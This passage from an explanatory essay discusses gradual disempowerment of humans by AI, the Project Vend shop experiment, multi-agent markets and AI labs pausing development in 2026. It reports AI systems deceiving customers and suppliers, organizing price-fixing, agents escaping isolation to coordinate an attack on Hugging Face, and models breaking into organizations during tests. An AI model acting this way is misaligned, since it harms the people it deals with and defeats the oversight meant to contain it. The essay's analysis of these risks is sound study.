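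A firm whose rivals use cheaper AI labour has to follow or lose business, as Marx argued about competition. Companies can copy a program in minutes, while a person takes years to train, and young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Labour receives more than half of all income in most rich countries, so as wages shrink, people's choices as customers will influence firms less. People might grow richer at first even as their share of income falls, but later they could be unable to outbid machines for land and energy.

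**Culture.** Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, which limits how much a successful idea can harm those people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AI systems write most of what people read and also pass ideas to one another, an idea could spread widely while ruining the people who hold it.

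A government needs officials and police who will obey. In October 1989 East German forces in Leipzig held back from attacking some 70,000 demonstrators, and the regime fell within weeks. Automated police would not have the same reasons to hold back. Citizens might still vote, but AI systems would draft the laws and advise the ministers, and few people would understand the results.

Kulveit and colleagues expect each failure to worsen the others. Companies enriched by AI can lobby for looser rules, and a culture shaped by AI can make it seem sensible to hand AI more decisions. People normally use one system to correct another, as when governments restricted CFCs, but that remedy fails if all the systems drift away from human interests together. The argument relies only on the weak reading of the claim that capitalism has an objective, because the result can happen without anyone aiming at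 it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act in ways that weren't really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than others. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. The study measured the potential for harm to individuals within conversations, so it can't show that institutions are slipping out of human control.

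### Who would still be in charge

Graeme's point about the owners is also the main objection to Kulveit and colleagues. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that wages may vanish, but argues that the income would go to people who own capital. Their AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. A few people would gain enormous power over everyone else, which would be terrible, but humanity as a whole wouldn't have lost control. The post also argues that rulers and AI company heads would be unlikely to let themselves be pushed aside if their own AI systems told them the truth about what was coming, and that only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop.

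One of the paper's co-authors replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant added that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. Being able to do so matters most to people with little wealth, and the poorer half of the world's population owns only about 2 per cent of the total.

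One weakness of the comparison with kings, as a commenter pointed out, is that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, another revolution drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. If AI systems took power in the same way, people would notice, and it would look more like a sudden takeover than the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

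A better reply is that competition could push even a few powerful actors to give up control to AI. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a century and his AI then takes over. If those who accept grow faster, the others have to accept too or fall behind. The strength of this pressure depends partly on the number of competitors, because two governments and a handful of companies can negotiate more easily than thousands of firms.

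The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people are selfish and often incompetent. The co-author asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the institution, officials might end up approving decisions that no person had made, and if it served the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship.

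Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory contains only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people who see themselves losing ground to organize and fight, which could slow or redirect the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. His objection seems strongest for the early stages. In the second row of the table, owners still lose 13 per cent of output in a strike, but by the third row they lose very little. Governments also took decades to act on lead and tobacco, even though citizens had all their usual means of pressure.

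### An AI that keeps a shop

Nobody has built an ascended corporation, but Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried something similar on a very small scale in 2025. They put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and asked people to fill the fridge, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to nearly everyone who asked.

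Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the project's second phase. The most useful changes were mundane, such as requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds.

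The two agents also nearly signed an illegal contract. An employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the chief executive called the idea brilliant. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it tended to miss the same things. A human manager and employee have at least had different experiences, but a company staffed by copies of one model could have a full set of committees that all make the same mistakes.

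Claudius was too eager to please to resemble a ruthless corporation. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. But this may reflect its instructions and training more than how AI behaves in general. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. During the tests, it promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it lied to suppliers about its other offers. When several models competed, it organized a price-fixing agreement.

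The customers were simulated, and the model may have treated the task as a game, but nobody told it to form a cartel. In the United States, people can go to prison for fixing prices, a deterrent that a vending agent doesn't face.

### When agents trade with agents

AI systems can also fix prices without anyone organizing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Microsoft researchers found a different problem in Magentic Marketplace, their simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers. The agents tended to take the first offer, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would spend money on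 speed, as trading firms did when they built microwave towers.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify markets of AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they simply grew, and by how easily their effects reach the human economy. They think current practice is leading to an unplanned market with few barriers to the human economy, so a crash among agents could quickly spread there. They propose, among other things, giving everybody's agent the same budget to bid for scarce resources. In terms of Negishi's theorem, this would make the market's weights on each person's welfare more equal, although someone with a better agent could still get more from the same budget.

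*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from several of the same researchers, comes closer to the claim that markets are superintelligent. It argues that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents that buy skills from one another. In that case, making each agent safe wouldn't make the network safe, just as having honest traders doesn't prevent a market crash. Its proposed remedies include markets closed off from the rest of the economy, auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight.

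The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can cooperate without a market. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This bears on the argument that an AI conspiracy would fail for the same reasons coups often do. The agents weren't trying to take power, but getting hundreds of them to cooperate was much easier than it would be with soldiers.

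### Can competing laboratories stop?

The companies that build these systems also compete with each other, so their conduct in 2026 tests whether competition lets any of them stop. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

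By the end of August both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding work back. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. The companies' own posts, along with reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters, give this record:

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | How long |
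|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
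| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The second and third proposals need other parties to agree, and competition law often forbids rivals to restrict output together.

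Mark Zuckerberg thought no general slowdown was necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

Marxists could read Anthropic's February decision as making Marx's "external coercive laws" part of company policy. They would add that the companies paused after the break-ins, when their own products had embarrassed them, and that they kept releasing new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest training run resumed.

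Defenders of markets can answer that firms gave up time and revenue without any law requiring it, because unsafe products are bad for business. Investors didn't seem to be deserting OpenAI either. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though it might not succeed in raising that money.

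The pauses are a problem for Guillaume Verdon's claim that nobody has the power to stop progress, since two companies did stop parts of it. He could reply that the rest of the industry carried on, and Nick Land could call the pauses another attempt at containment that won't last. AI safety researchers would conclude only that people can still halt these systems while the systems depend on them, and may not be able to halt more capable ones.

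So far the evidence favours a modest version of the Marxist reading. Companies have paused for weeks after causing an accident, but none has yet given up a lead for long to prevent one. OpenAI's latest pause could change that. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access. If OpenAI keeps its newest model off the market while Google and Anthropic sell theirs widely, it will be hard to argue that competition leaves a company no choice.

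Some of the pressure to slow down came from staff. Employees made their case in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The companies have to listen to such people because they need them to build the next model. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a laboratory needs fewer researchers, their resignations put less pressure on it.
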